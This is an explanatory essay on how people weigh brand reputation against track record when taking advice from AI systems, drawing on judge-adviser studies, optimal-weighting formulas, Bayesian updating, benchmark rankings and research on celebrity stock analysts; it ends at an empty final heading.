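# Brand reputation and track record in how people weight advice from AI systems

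## What does it mean to give advice the right weight?

People who take advice from an AI system can judge it by its brand reputation or by its track record. Brand reputation is what people believe about a provider from its name, fame and publicity, rather than from checking its answers. A track record is how often an adviser has been right on similar tasks. The two often agree, since a company can become famous by being right, but they can also differ.

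Suppose a shopkeeper has to order gift boxes for December and expects to sell 100. She asks two AI assistants for a forecast. The famous one, whose maker is in the news every week, forecasts 150. The other, whose maker she had barely heard of a year ago, forecasts 110, and its forecasts came closer than the famous one's to her actual sales in nine of the past twelve months. How far should she move from 100, and towards which number?

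Someone deciding how much weight to give a piece of advice may go by the provider's name, whether the source is a machine or a person, its stated accuracy, or its observed accuracy. Stated accuracy is a figure or claim that somebody tells her, while observed accuracy is what she sees in use once she learns which answers were right. In ordinary life these cues come together, because a famous company usually also advertises its test scores. Experimenters separate their effects by holding some cues fixed while varying another.

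In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), people estimated how many individuals were in a photograph and then all received the same advice, labeled either as an algorithm's or as the average guess of 5,000 other people. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) also kept the advice identical and changed the label. Participants were told that the adviser was 80% accurate, while its real accuracy ran from 73% to 81% depending on the task. They never learned the correct answers, so they could not observe the adviser's accuracy themselves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants heard nothing about the adviser's quality but saw the correct answer after every round, so observed accuracy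 was their only guide. None of these three studies put a company's name on the advice.

### Measuring the weight

All three studies are judge-adviser experiments, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. In one of them, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students first estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, along with their own first estimate and one from another student, identified only by a letter. In Yaniv's sample question, the first estimate is 1905 and the estimate of "advisor K" is 1830. The students then gave a final estimate for each question, and earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. They never saw the right answers, and the adviser changed from question to question, so no adviser could build up a reputation.

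The first estimate is what makes the design work. Without it, an observer cannot tell a person who followed the advice from a person who would have given that answer anyway. The measure that comes out of it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the shopkeeper starts at 100, is advised 150 and settles on 120, she has moved 20 of the 50 units toward the advice, so the weight is 20/50 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. Yaniv's students gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, consistent with a general tendency to discount advice.

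The formula works only with numerical answers, which matters for anyone comparing the weights of two brands. For yes-or-no questions, researchers have to count changes of mind instead. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, rated their confidence, saw the predictions of one or several AI systems and then decided again. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead used a slider between two answers, which turns a choice into a number. Most of what a chat assistant produces is free text, which has no such scale.

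The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers drop these cases, so the data omit people whose first estimate the advice confirmed, even if it made them more confident. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the weight is defined but erratic. With a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final estimate of 105, for example, the weight is 2.5. In Yaniv's study, more than 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice. In the study by Love and colleagues, 26% of the weights fell below 0 or above 1, probably because participants answered by moving a slider with a mouse, and a small slip matters more when the advice is close to the first estimate. Researchers usually count weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. Love and colleagues found that this created peaks at 0 and 1 in their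 data, which a reader would naturally mistake for people who ignore advice and people who copy it.

An average can also mislead by hiding how people use advice. Someone who fully adopts the advice on three questions in ten and ignores it on the other seven has a mean weight of 0.3, and so does someone who moves three tenths of the way toward it every time. Love and colleagues credit this point to earlier work by the psychologists Soll and Larrick. It matters for brands because a famous name might make people copy advice more often without making them move further on each question.

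The method of averaging can change how much weight people appear to give advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts for a city with advice presented as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaging each person's ratios gave weights of 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. Fitting one weight per source to all rounds at once gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which moved the city's system from last to first. The two methods can differ this much because the fitted weight counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first estimate. The differences between sources in the averaged figures were small enough to be chance, and the sources advised on different tasks, so the study does not settle which source people prefer. It does show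 that weights from two studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

### Trust and reliance

The weight of advice measures what people do with advice, which can differ from what they report in surveys about AI companies. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) follows a common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is acting on that party's advice. People sometimes accept advice from a system they have reservations about. Love and colleagues review several studies in which reported trust was a poor guide to behaviour, and one group of researchers found the mismatch large enough to call it a "trust reliance paradox". A shopkeeper may well tell a pollster that she trusts a famous assistant more, yet give its advice little weight when she orders stock.

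Neither high trust nor high reliance is good in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It also argues against using agreement with the AI as the only measure, since a user who accepts everything from an accurate system performs well while merely complying. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise argues that people should follow advice when it helps and set it aside when it does not.

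That is a sensible goal but a harsh test of any single decision. Someone who follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will sometimes accept a wrong answer without having made a mistake, because they could not have known beforehand which answers were wrong. A fairer definition of overreliance is following advice more than its accuracy warrants. This requires a standard for how much weight advice of a given accuracy should get.

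### The best weight

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive such a standard. They assume that the person's errors and the adviser's errors are unbiased, meaning that neither guesses too high or too low on average, and independent, meaning that one's error gives no clue to the other's. Let *w* be the weight of advice. The final estimate is then (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice, and its mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, is

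(1 − *w*)² × own error variance + *w*² × adviser's error variance

The variance here is the square of the typical error, or error spread. The expression is smallest when

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

Suppose the shopkeeper's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 boxes and the assistant's have one of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the assistant's advice is 400/500 = 0.8. The mean squared error is then 80, compared with 400 if she ignores the advice and 100 if she copies it. The best weight is below 1 because her own estimate, though less accurate, still adds information.

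The right weight therefore depends on the accuracy of the person taking the advice as well as the adviser's. An experienced buyer with an error spread of 10 should give the same assistant a weight of 0.5, which is always the best weight when both are equally accurate. Yaniv's sample question, about the year a canal opened, happens to illustrate this. The initial estimate was 1905 and the advice was 1830, so a weight of 0.5 gives 1867 or 1868, close to the correct answer of 1869. The students' mean weight of 0.27 would have given about 1885.

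Now suppose that the shopkeeper gives the famous assistant a weight of 0.8 because of its name, but its real error spread on her kind of question is 20, the same as hers. The best weight is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 200. At 0.8 the error is 0.04 × 400 + 0.64 × 400 = 272, which is 36% higher. The table adds an adviser much worse than she is, and a column for a cautious weight of 0.3, roughly the average in judge-adviser studies. Her own spread is 20 throughout, so ignoring the advice always gives a mean squared error of 400.

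| Adviser's real error spread | Best weight | Mean squared error at the best weight | At a weight of 0.8 | At a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 205 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 200 | 272 | 232 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 320 | 1,040 | 340 |

Giving advice a weight of 0.8 is worse than ignoring it once the adviser's spread passes about 24.5. The cautious weight is never worse than ignoring the advice in these three cases, but with the good adviser it leaves the error at 205 when it could have fallen to 80, which gives up about two fifths of the possible gain. People are likely to make the same mistake with an unknown provider that has an excellent record, by giving its advice too little weight.

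The extra mean squared error from a wrong weight is the square of its distance from the best weight, times the sum of the two variances. In the example that is 0.3² × 800 = 72. An error of 0.1 in the weight would add only 8, so a brand name can be useful without being an exact guide to accuracy. Bednarik and Schultze similarly conclude that weighting by perceived accuracy beats plain averaging over a sizeable range of misperceptions about how good the adviser is. Averaging wins, though, when the two parties are nearly equal and the person badly misjudges which is better.

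Liu and Sinchaisri use the same relation in reverse, to infer people's beliefs about an adviser's accuracy from the weight they give its advice. A weight of 0.4 implies that the shopkeeper treats the assistant's error variance as one and a half times her own. A weight of 0.8 implies that she treats it as a quarter of her own, which is a strong belief to base on a name. The inference depends on the assumption that she combines the numbers in this linear way.

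The benchmark assumes the two errors are independent, which is doubtful if she made her first estimate after reading the material the assistant was trained on, or after asking a similar assistant. If both error spreads are 20 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is still 0.5, but the mean squared error is 300 instead of 200. If both estimates are biased in the same direction, no weighting removes the shared bias. She also has to know both error spreads, including her own, which few people have ever measured.

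People do have some description of the adviser, and it affects how much weight they give the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.32 when the description suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. This was the only feature of people or tasks they tested that independently predicted the overall weight. They warn that people may give too much weight to inaccurate advice that sounds good and too little to accurate advice that does not.

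Knowing an adviser's real accuracy does not fully correct the weight people give its advice. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated the best weight for each decision from the information available to the participant at that moment. Participants judged the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisers, and saw the correct answer each time. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the mean weight should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.36. Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but the difference was much smaller than the benchmark required. They also gave more weight to advisers that expressed higher confidence on average, although this was unrelated to accuracy. When the adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than they were, their final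 accuracy was 6 points below the adviser's, so they would have done better to copy it. In a second experiment, a new group saw their own accuracy and the adviser's before each round of trials, and the errors persisted.

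## When is it sensible to judge an adviser by its name?

How much weight advice deserves depends on the adviser's accuracy, which a first-time user of an AI assistant has had no chance to measure. She usually knows the provider's name, though, and it can stand in for a track record because other people have used the provider's products and talk about them. The provider also has something to lose if its products turn out badly.

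### What a firm risks by disappointing its customers

Economists worked out this second reason long before AI assistants existed. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a product whose quality buyers can judge only after buying it, when no court enforces promises. They assume that buyers tell each other everything they learn, so a firm that passes off a bad product as a good one loses all its future customers for good products. That threat alone does not keep firms honest. In a fully competitive market, the price of a good product only just covers the cost of making it, so future sales bring no profit. The firm therefore loses nothing by giving up those sales and gains by cheating once.

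A price above cost solves the problem. Let the firm earn a margin *m* in every period if it keeps its promise, and a single larger gain *g* if it cheats and then loses its customers. At an interest rate of *r* per period, the honest income is worth *m*/*r* today and the cheat's gain is worth *g*/(1 + *r*), so honesty pays as long as

*g* / *m* < (1 + *r*) / *r*

At 5% per period the right-hand side is 21, so cheating for one period is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 periods' margin. The period is the time between purchases. When it is short, a cheat has little time to profit before customers leave, so Klein and Leffler expect reputation to work better for things people buy often. An assistant that people use daily and pay for monthly fits that description.

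The margin attracts rivals, and firms compete it away by spending on things that are worthless without their name, such as a logo, a sign or an advertising campaign. Klein and Leffler compare this "brand name capital" to collateral, because the firm loses it if customers leave. They argue that even an uninformative advertisement can be useful to a buyer, since it shows that the firm has spent money it can recover only through future sales. The need for this spending also makes it harder for new firms to compete.

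AI companies put one name on large and small models and on each new generation, a practice that marketing researchers call umbrella branding. In *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, Wernerfelt (1988) models a firm that risks its reputation by launching a new product under the name of an established one. If the new product is bad, buyers may conclude that the old one is bad too, whereas under separate names they could still believe that one of the two was good. A firm with a bad new product therefore does better to give it a different name, so buyers can take a shared name as a sign of quality if the firm has enough reputation to lose.

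This works only if customers punish the whole range for one bad product, and there is some evidence that they do. Rasmusen (2016) mentions research on a firm with a sizeable market share that put its brand name on a new product. The product failed, and existing customers then bought less of the parent brand. The guarantee is still incomplete. Hakenes and Peitz, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, find that a firm using one name for several products may still choose low quality some of the time.

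A bigger difficulty for AI is that customers may not notice bad quality. The shopkeeper finds out in January whether her December forecast was good, but someone who asks an assistant to explain a clause in a lease may never learn that the answer was wrong, and errors that nobody notices don't hurt the provider.

### The name as a starting belief

Suppose the shopkeeper treats each provider's name as a small record inherited from other users. The famous assistant's name counts as 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and the unknown assistant's as 6 right and 4 wrong, so she initially estimates their accuracy at 16/20 = 0.8 and 6/10 = 0.6. The ratio of right to wrong answers sets how accurate she expects an assistant to be, and the total sets how sure she is. She is surer about the famous assistant, so it takes more evidence to change her mind about it.

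She now puts the same questions to both assistants, choosing ones she can check, such as whether a product will sell out by the weekend. A standard model in Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives a simple rule for updating her estimates:

estimate = (starting right + observed right) / (starting total + observed total)

After ten questions the famous assistant has 7 right and the unknown one has 9. The estimates are

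famous: (16 + 7) / (20 + 10) = 23/30 = 0.767

unknown: (6 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 15/20 = 0.75

The unknown assistant has done better on every question set she has checked, and she should still slightly prefer the famous one. Someone who saw only those ten questions might think the name had dazzled her. After twenty questions at the same rates, the estimates are

famous: (16 + 14) / (20 + 20) = 30/40 = 0.75

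unknown: (6 + 18) / (10 + 20) = 24/30 = 0.80

The name should now lose. The estimates cross at about twelve questions.

Neither lead is decisive. After ten questions, the same model gives the famous assistant only about a 55% chance of being the more accurate one, and after twenty it gives the unknown one about a 70% chance. The shopkeeper loses very little if she switches a few questions late. After a hundred questions at these rates, the estimated accuracies are 0.72 for the famous assistant and 0.87 for the unknown one, so staying with the famous one would mean about 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions.

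The rule assumes that the starting counts are real evidence about the assistant she is using now, that accuracy stays fixed, and that old questions resemble new ones. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### One name, many models

Models of different sizes under one name can differ a lot. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models could not look anything up and were instructed to answer only if they were confident. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly, and the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16%.

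These percentages include the questions a model declined to answer. A user cares more about how often the answers she gets are right. The published scores imply that, leaving aside partly correct answers, Opus was right in about 54% of the cases where it gave an answer and Haiku in about 42%. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting had a better overall score than either, 39%, but by the same calculation it was right in only about 44% of the cases where it gave an answer, because it usually guessed when it did not know. Even a good record can therefore mislead someone who uses the wrong measure. Models from three different companies led in the six fields, so no single name was the best choice for everything.

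The model behind a name can also change without notice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI providers disclose about the models they serve. All nine offer software developers dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version is answering users. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

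*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an attempt to detect changes to AI models from outside the companies that run them. For more than four months, researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) run by ten providers. They looked for shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to its next piece of text, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They call undisclosed changes pervasive, although about 85% of the endpoints showed none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models that anyone can download and host, so the model's name may not identify the company running it. The method cannot show whether a change made the answers better or worse.

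Some changes resemble the cheating that Klein and Leffler describe. A company can save money by running a model at lower numerical precision. This can alter the model's answers, and users cannot see it when they pay. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting companies discloses the precision it uses. Unannounced changes also weaken the shopkeeper's own record, since the answers she checked last spring may have come from a different model.

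She can allow for all this by giving each piece of inherited evidence half weight. The famous name then counts as 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Her starting estimate is still 0.8, but she holds it less firmly. After the same ten questions it falls to (8 + 7)/(10 + 10) = 0.75, a tie with the unknown assistant.

| Questions checked | Famous name, full evidence (16 and 4) | Famous name, half evidence (8 and 2) | Unknown name (6 and 4) |
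|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.800 |

Halving the famous name's evidence moves the crossing point only from about twelve questions to ten. Halving only the unknown assistant's evidence, to 3 and 2, moves it to about seven, and halving both moves it to about six. In this example, her low opinion of the unknown assistant delays the switch more than her high opinion of the famous one does.

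A more basic objection is that fame may come from publicity and have little to do with right answers. In Klein and Leffler's theory, advertising shows that a firm has money at stake, not that its product is the best buy. They also cite work by the economist Schmalensee showing that, if buyers trust whoever advertises most, fly-by-night producers may advertise the most while selling the worst goods. The number of people who praise an assistant also matters little if most of them are repeating what they heard, because their praise adds nothing to the few checks that started it. If the shopkeeper thinks a provider's fame is pure publicity, she should start both assistants at 6 and 4. After ten questions, her estimates would be 0.65 and 0.75.

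### What earlier models reveal about the next one

A company's past models are some guide to its next one, because it often trains them with similar methods and priorities. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers some support. It found that a single factor, general capability, accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on many tests. Models that scored high on a second, much weaker factor tended to do well at tasks that involve operating a computer over many steps and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all versions of Claude, spanning several generations, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A provider's strengths and weaknesses can therefore outlast a single model, though the factor was only borderline significant.

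A model's record on one kind of task also partly predicts its performance on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 tests, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on every test. The figure was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Part of this correlation probably comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, so it may overstate how well one test distinguishes among the few best models.

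Some new models improve on their predecessors much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 came out ten weeks apart in early 2026 and scored 155.6 and 156.3 on Epoch AI's capability scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro was much larger. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate fell by 55% on questions that require a web search and by 35% on questions that require recall.

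That upgrade did not fix one fault, which was guessing instead of admitting ignorance. The AA-Omniscience test measures this with a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a rate of 88% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, then found that the rate fell by 38 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. By the autumn the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, the lowest of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test with somewhat different questions. A user who had correctly learned in 2025 that Google's models guess too much would have been badly out of date a year later.

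The overall rankings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test are a fair summary of how much a name is worth. The test scores each model by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in November 2025 with 4.8. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 26. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 43, and on the revised test Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48. Someone who chose the previous winner's company would have missed the top model each time. But Anthropic was first or second in all four rankings, so its name was a good guide to being near the top. The leading score rose from 4.8 to 54 even though the revised questions lower most models' scores, so a year-old record is likely to understate what a leading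 provider's current model can do.

A provider's name is a weaker guide to which questions its models will get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Being from the same company raised this agreement by only 6.6 points in the first set and 2.2 in the second. The 6.6 points exclude the effect of a shared underlying architecture, which is common among models from one company and added another 7.6 points. Even so, one company's errors are nearly as informative about a rival's models as about its own next model. The shopkeeper also gains less than she might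 expect from asking a second famous assistant to confirm the first one's answer.

These measurements make it hard to defend either fully counting the evidence a famous name provides or ignoring it, though they don't establish exactly how much to discount it.

### When relying on a name is a mistake

Researchers often study preferences for famous names with label experiments, which show people the same content under different source names. If participants know nothing about the sources except their names, they can reasonably use their prior beliefs to give more weight to the famous one, even though the experimenter knows that the content is identical. Relying on a name is an error only if people keep doing it despite sufficient contrary evidence.

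How much evidence is enough depends on the starting belief, which experimenters can rarely observe, but the shopkeeper's example suggests a limit. After twenty questions, her estimate for the unknown assistant is 0.80, and at the same rates it keeps rising. Beyond that point, she could not justify preferring the famous assistant even if she were certain that it is right 80% of the time. A study can show this kind of error if participants see enough of both advisers' results on tasks like the one they face and have reason to believe those results. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who use AI systems revise their beliefs in this way.

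People can also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a reputable adviser too quickly. One wrong answer at the start should lower the shopkeeper's estimate for the famous assistant only from 0.8 to 16/21, or about 0.76.

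## How have people weighed fame against accuracy in human advisers?

Investors have long had to decide how much to trust famous stock analysts, and share prices reflect their decisions. An analyst at a brokerage firm forecasts several companies' earnings per share (profit divided by number of shares). Each company later announces the actual figure, so anyone can check whose forecast was closest. When an analyst raises or lowers a forecast, the share price usually moves. A larger move for the same size of revision means that investors gave that analyst more weight.

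### Press coverage and share prices

Bonner, Hugon and Walther (2007), in *Investor Reaction to Celebrity Analysts*, used these price moves to test whether fame affects investors' reactions independently of accuracy. They counted how often each analyst in a random sample appeared in a large press database. Prices moved more when an analyst with more coverage revised a forecast, even after they controlled for the analyst's past accuracy, the accuracy of the revised forecast and any awards the analyst had won.

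Fame could have this effect because more people hear about a famous analyst's forecasts. Bonner and colleagues read a random selection of the press coverage and concluded that this was probably not the reason. They also found that prices tended to correct when the companies announced their earnings, which suggests that investors had overreacted to the famous analysts. If investors had given those analysts the right weight, the announcements would not, on average, have undone any of the earlier price move. For example, if revisions by famous analysts lifted a $50 share to $52 and the announcements brought it back, on average, to $51, investors would have given the revisions about twice the weight they deserved.

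Bonner and colleagues could not rule out that press coverage accompanies some quality in analysts that they measured badly or not at all. Journalists may prefer to call analysts who understand an industry well, and investors may know this. Hidden quality would justify a strong reaction but would not explain why prices then corrected, so the correction is better evidence than the reaction that fame itself had an effect. In Kellogg Insight's *Celebrity Analyst Influence on the Stock Market* (2007), Walther reports no compelling evidence that the celebrities' earnings forecasts were more accurate. She advises investors to check analysts' past results before deciding whom to rely on.

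The coverage dates from 1997 to 1999, during a boom in technology shares, and the effect may have been unusually large then. Even the analysts' employers seem to have cared less about accuracy in those years. Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* found that accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage, but so were analysts who were more optimistic than their peers. During the boom, these moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

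### Are star analysts better?

Some analysts become famous through a vote by their customers. Each spring the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks professional fund managers to rate analysts on stock picking, earnings forecasts, written reports and service, and names the winners to its All-American team. By the magazine's own survey, senior analysts averaged more than $500,000 in cash pay in 2006, and All-Americans more than $1.4 million. Like the shopkeeper's starting belief, the title comes from other users, but these users are professionals who have worked with the analyst for a year or more.

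Stickel (1992), in *Reputation and Performance among Security Analysts*, found that All-Americans forecast more accurately than other analysts and updated their forecasts more often. Forecasting gets easier as the earnings announcement approaches, so he compared All-Americans with other analysts who had issued forecasts for the same company at about the same date. Stock prices rose more after All-Americans' large upward revisions than after other analysts', but reactions to large downward revisions were almost the same.

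*Are all analysts equal?* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2004) found that star analysts were at most slightly more accurate than others. It used annual forecasts from 1984 to 2002, as they stood six months before the end of each company's financial year, and ranked each analyst against the others who covered the same company. Scores ran from 0 for the least accurate to 1 for the most, with an average of 0.5. In the year after winning the title, All-Americans averaged 0.531, compared with 0.503 for other analysts of the same companies. The advantage disappeared when errors were measured in cents per share, with a median miss of 16.8 cents for the All-Americans and 16.6 for the others.

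The work covered more than 13,000 analysts, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Star status among financial analysts overrated, new study says*. In it, Chan says that the best and the worst differed by less than one cent a share on average, and that stardom may be "more of a publicity game".

Chan and colleagues also found that analysts' track records were a poor guide to their later accuracy. Of the quarter of analysts who had been most accurate over the previous three years, 21% were in the top quarter again the next year, while 16% fell to the bottom quarter and 24% stopped forecasting. During the ranking period, the median miss was 12.7 cents for the top quarter and 20.1 cents for the bottom quarter. A year later the figures were 14.5 and 14.9, so nearly all of the gap had come from luck or something else that did not last.

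Chan and colleagues also picked out the tenth of analysts with the best accuracy scores in a single year. These analysts' average score fell from 0.95 that year to 0.519 the next, slightly below the 0.531 of the magazine's All-Americans. That difference is weak evidence by itself, but a regression that controlled for experience, brokerage size and accuracy over the previous three years also favored the All-Americans. Being an All-American added 2.6 points out of 100 to the next year's score, while being in the top tenth for current-year accuracy subtracted 1.5.

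Fund managers' opinions predicted analysts' accuracy better than one year of measured accuracy did. This can happen because a short record on hard questions contains a lot of luck. The median analyst in the data followed about seven companies, so a one-year record held only about seven annual forecasts. A reputation that many customers built over years can reflect more evidence than that.

The employer's name was informative too. Brokerages with more than 50 analysts scored 0.62 on average, compared with 0.44 for those with fewer than five, although the difference in the median miss was again small, 14.0 cents against 15.7. Good brokerages also stayed good more often than good individuals did. Of the brokerages in the top quarter, 28% were still there a year later and 17% had dropped to the bottom. Averaging over many analysts removes some of the luck, and a large firm has lasting advantages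 that a person takes years to acquire. For example, Chan points out that a chief executive will probably take a call from Goldman Sachs.

Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, studied the All-Americans and a competing list in *The Wall Street Journal* from 1993 to 2005. They found that recognition mattered most for getting onto either list. HKUST (2013), the university where Li worked, reports that the accuracy of recommendations had the smallest effect of all the factors they tested for the All-American list, at 3.83%. The *Journal* said it ranked analysts purely on performance, but its entry rules favored people at big firms. An analyst had to cover at least five qualifying stocks in an industry, normally including two of the ten largest. In 2001, only 1,370 of more than 4,000 analysts were eligible.

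In the year after their selection, the magazine's stars did no better than other analysts on recommendations or forecasts, and the *Journal*'s stars made significantly worse recommendations than the others did. A list based on last year's best results will include many analysts who were lucky, so their advantage should fade, but luck does not explain why the *Journal*'s stars then did worse than other analysts.

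Fang and Yasuda (2013), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 392,711 recommendations made between 1993 and 2009. They simulated putting a dollar into each stock that a group of analysts newly recommended and holding it for 30 days, then compared the groups' risk-adjusted returns. Buying at the close of the day before publication returned 2.89% a month on All-Americans' "buy" recommendations and 2.31% on other analysts'. Big clients can often buy that early because they hear an analyst's view before the public does. Investors without this access could gain about 0.3% a month, and only from the "buy" recommendations of analysts who had come first or second in their sector.

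Fang and Yasuda conclude that skill explains at least part of the stars' advantage over other analysts. They tested three other explanations. If the stars had only been lucky before the vote, their advantage should have faded afterwards, but it stayed almost the same size. If their fame alone had pushed up the prices of whatever they recommended, the gains should have reversed once the excitement passed, as prices tended to in Bonner and colleagues' study, but these gains did not. If the advantage came from the access to company managers that fame gave them, it should have shrunk after 2000, when a regulation barred American companies from giving analysts private information, but it persisted.

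The two teams disagree partly because they measure performance differently. Emery and Li compare an analyst's recommendations with an industry index and lower the analyst's score if the returns swing widely. Fang and Yasuda object that this can penalize an analyst whose recommendations earn more on average. An investor who follows one analyst has reason to care about the swings, but one who spreads money over all the stars' recommendations can mostly ignore them. Fang and Yasuda's result therefore supports following the stars as a group more strongly than following any one of them.

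The fund managers in their study, who had money at stake and dealt with the analysts constantly, did not cling to famous names. In 2002 and 2003, new rules and budget cuts drove many of the best stars out of the profession, and the fund managers had to fill the list again. They dropped some old stars who had been performing worse than other analysts and who continued to do so, and they promoted new ones who performed well both before and after. Yet by their own account, accuracy and stock picking rank near the bottom of the dozen or so qualities they look for, well below responsiveness.

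Fame from the press and fame from customers seem to deserve different weights. Investors overreacted to analysts whom journalists quoted often, while the customers' vote was at least slightly informative about analysts' future accuracy, and perhaps usefully so about their recommendations.

### Is accuracy the right thing to score?

Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, dispute the assumption behind all of this, that the best analyst is the one whose forecasts come closest. They imagine Analyst A, whose forecasts are always three cents below actual earnings, and Analyst B, whose forecasts are two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. B's forecasts are closer, but A's are more useful, because an investor who has noticed the pattern can add three cents and get the exact figure.

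The formula for the best weight of advice assumes that the adviser's errors are unbiased, so an investor has to remove any known bias first. Suppose the investor's own forecasts have an error spread of four cents (a variance of 16). Analyst B's variance is 4, so the best weight on B's forecast is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. Analyst A's forecasts have no error once the bias is removed, so the best weight on them is 1. An investor who copies A without noticing the bias will be three cents off every time and would do better to copy B.

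Hilary and Hsu tested this on quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006. Consistent analysts moved prices more, and the effect of consistency was two to four times as large as that of accuracy. An analyst who was one standard deviation more consistent than another drew a price reaction that was larger by about half the median reaction. Consistent analysts were also more likely to become All-Americans, so a list that seems to neglect accuracy may partly reward consistency, a more useful quality. However, the main test uses one consistency figure per analyst and company for the whole period, so it can't show whether investors learned from the record as it built up.

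Forecast consistency mattered more in companies with many institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, and accuracy mattered more in those with many small investors. Analysts had a reason to keep forecasts slightly low, because managers like to beat a forecast and may reward the analyst with better access. Professionals can recognize this, but in INSEAD Knowledge's *Analyst Forecasts*, Hilary warns that small investors may not, and advises them to consider the analyst's incentives instead of fixating on the number.

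Analysts can also be accurate fairly easily by repeating what the company says, because managers often publish guidance about their next earnings and have some power to steer the final figure towards it. Chen, Dai and Tan (2023), in *When does analyst reputation matter?*, found that reputable analysts rely on this guidance less than others do, especially when it contains good news or the outlook is uncertain. Any analyst who departs from guidance loses some accuracy, but reputable analysts gain more in return because their forecasts give investors more new information. Dai says in UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts* that a forecast can miss the reported figure and still help people make a better decision.

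This defense of famous analysts is plausible, but it could excuse almost any run of errors, so it needs independent evidence that the forecasts were informative. The usual evidence is how far the forecasts moved the price, but Bonner and colleagues showed that prices also move because a name is familiar. A lasting price change is better evidence of information than a large one, so Fang and Yasuda's finding that the gains did not reverse matters more than the size of the first price move.

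If the shopkeeper's assistant consistently forecasts about 15 boxes too many, she can subtract 15. To find that out, she has to record the size and direction of each error, because an accuracy percentage on a website would not show the pattern.

### Names without a record

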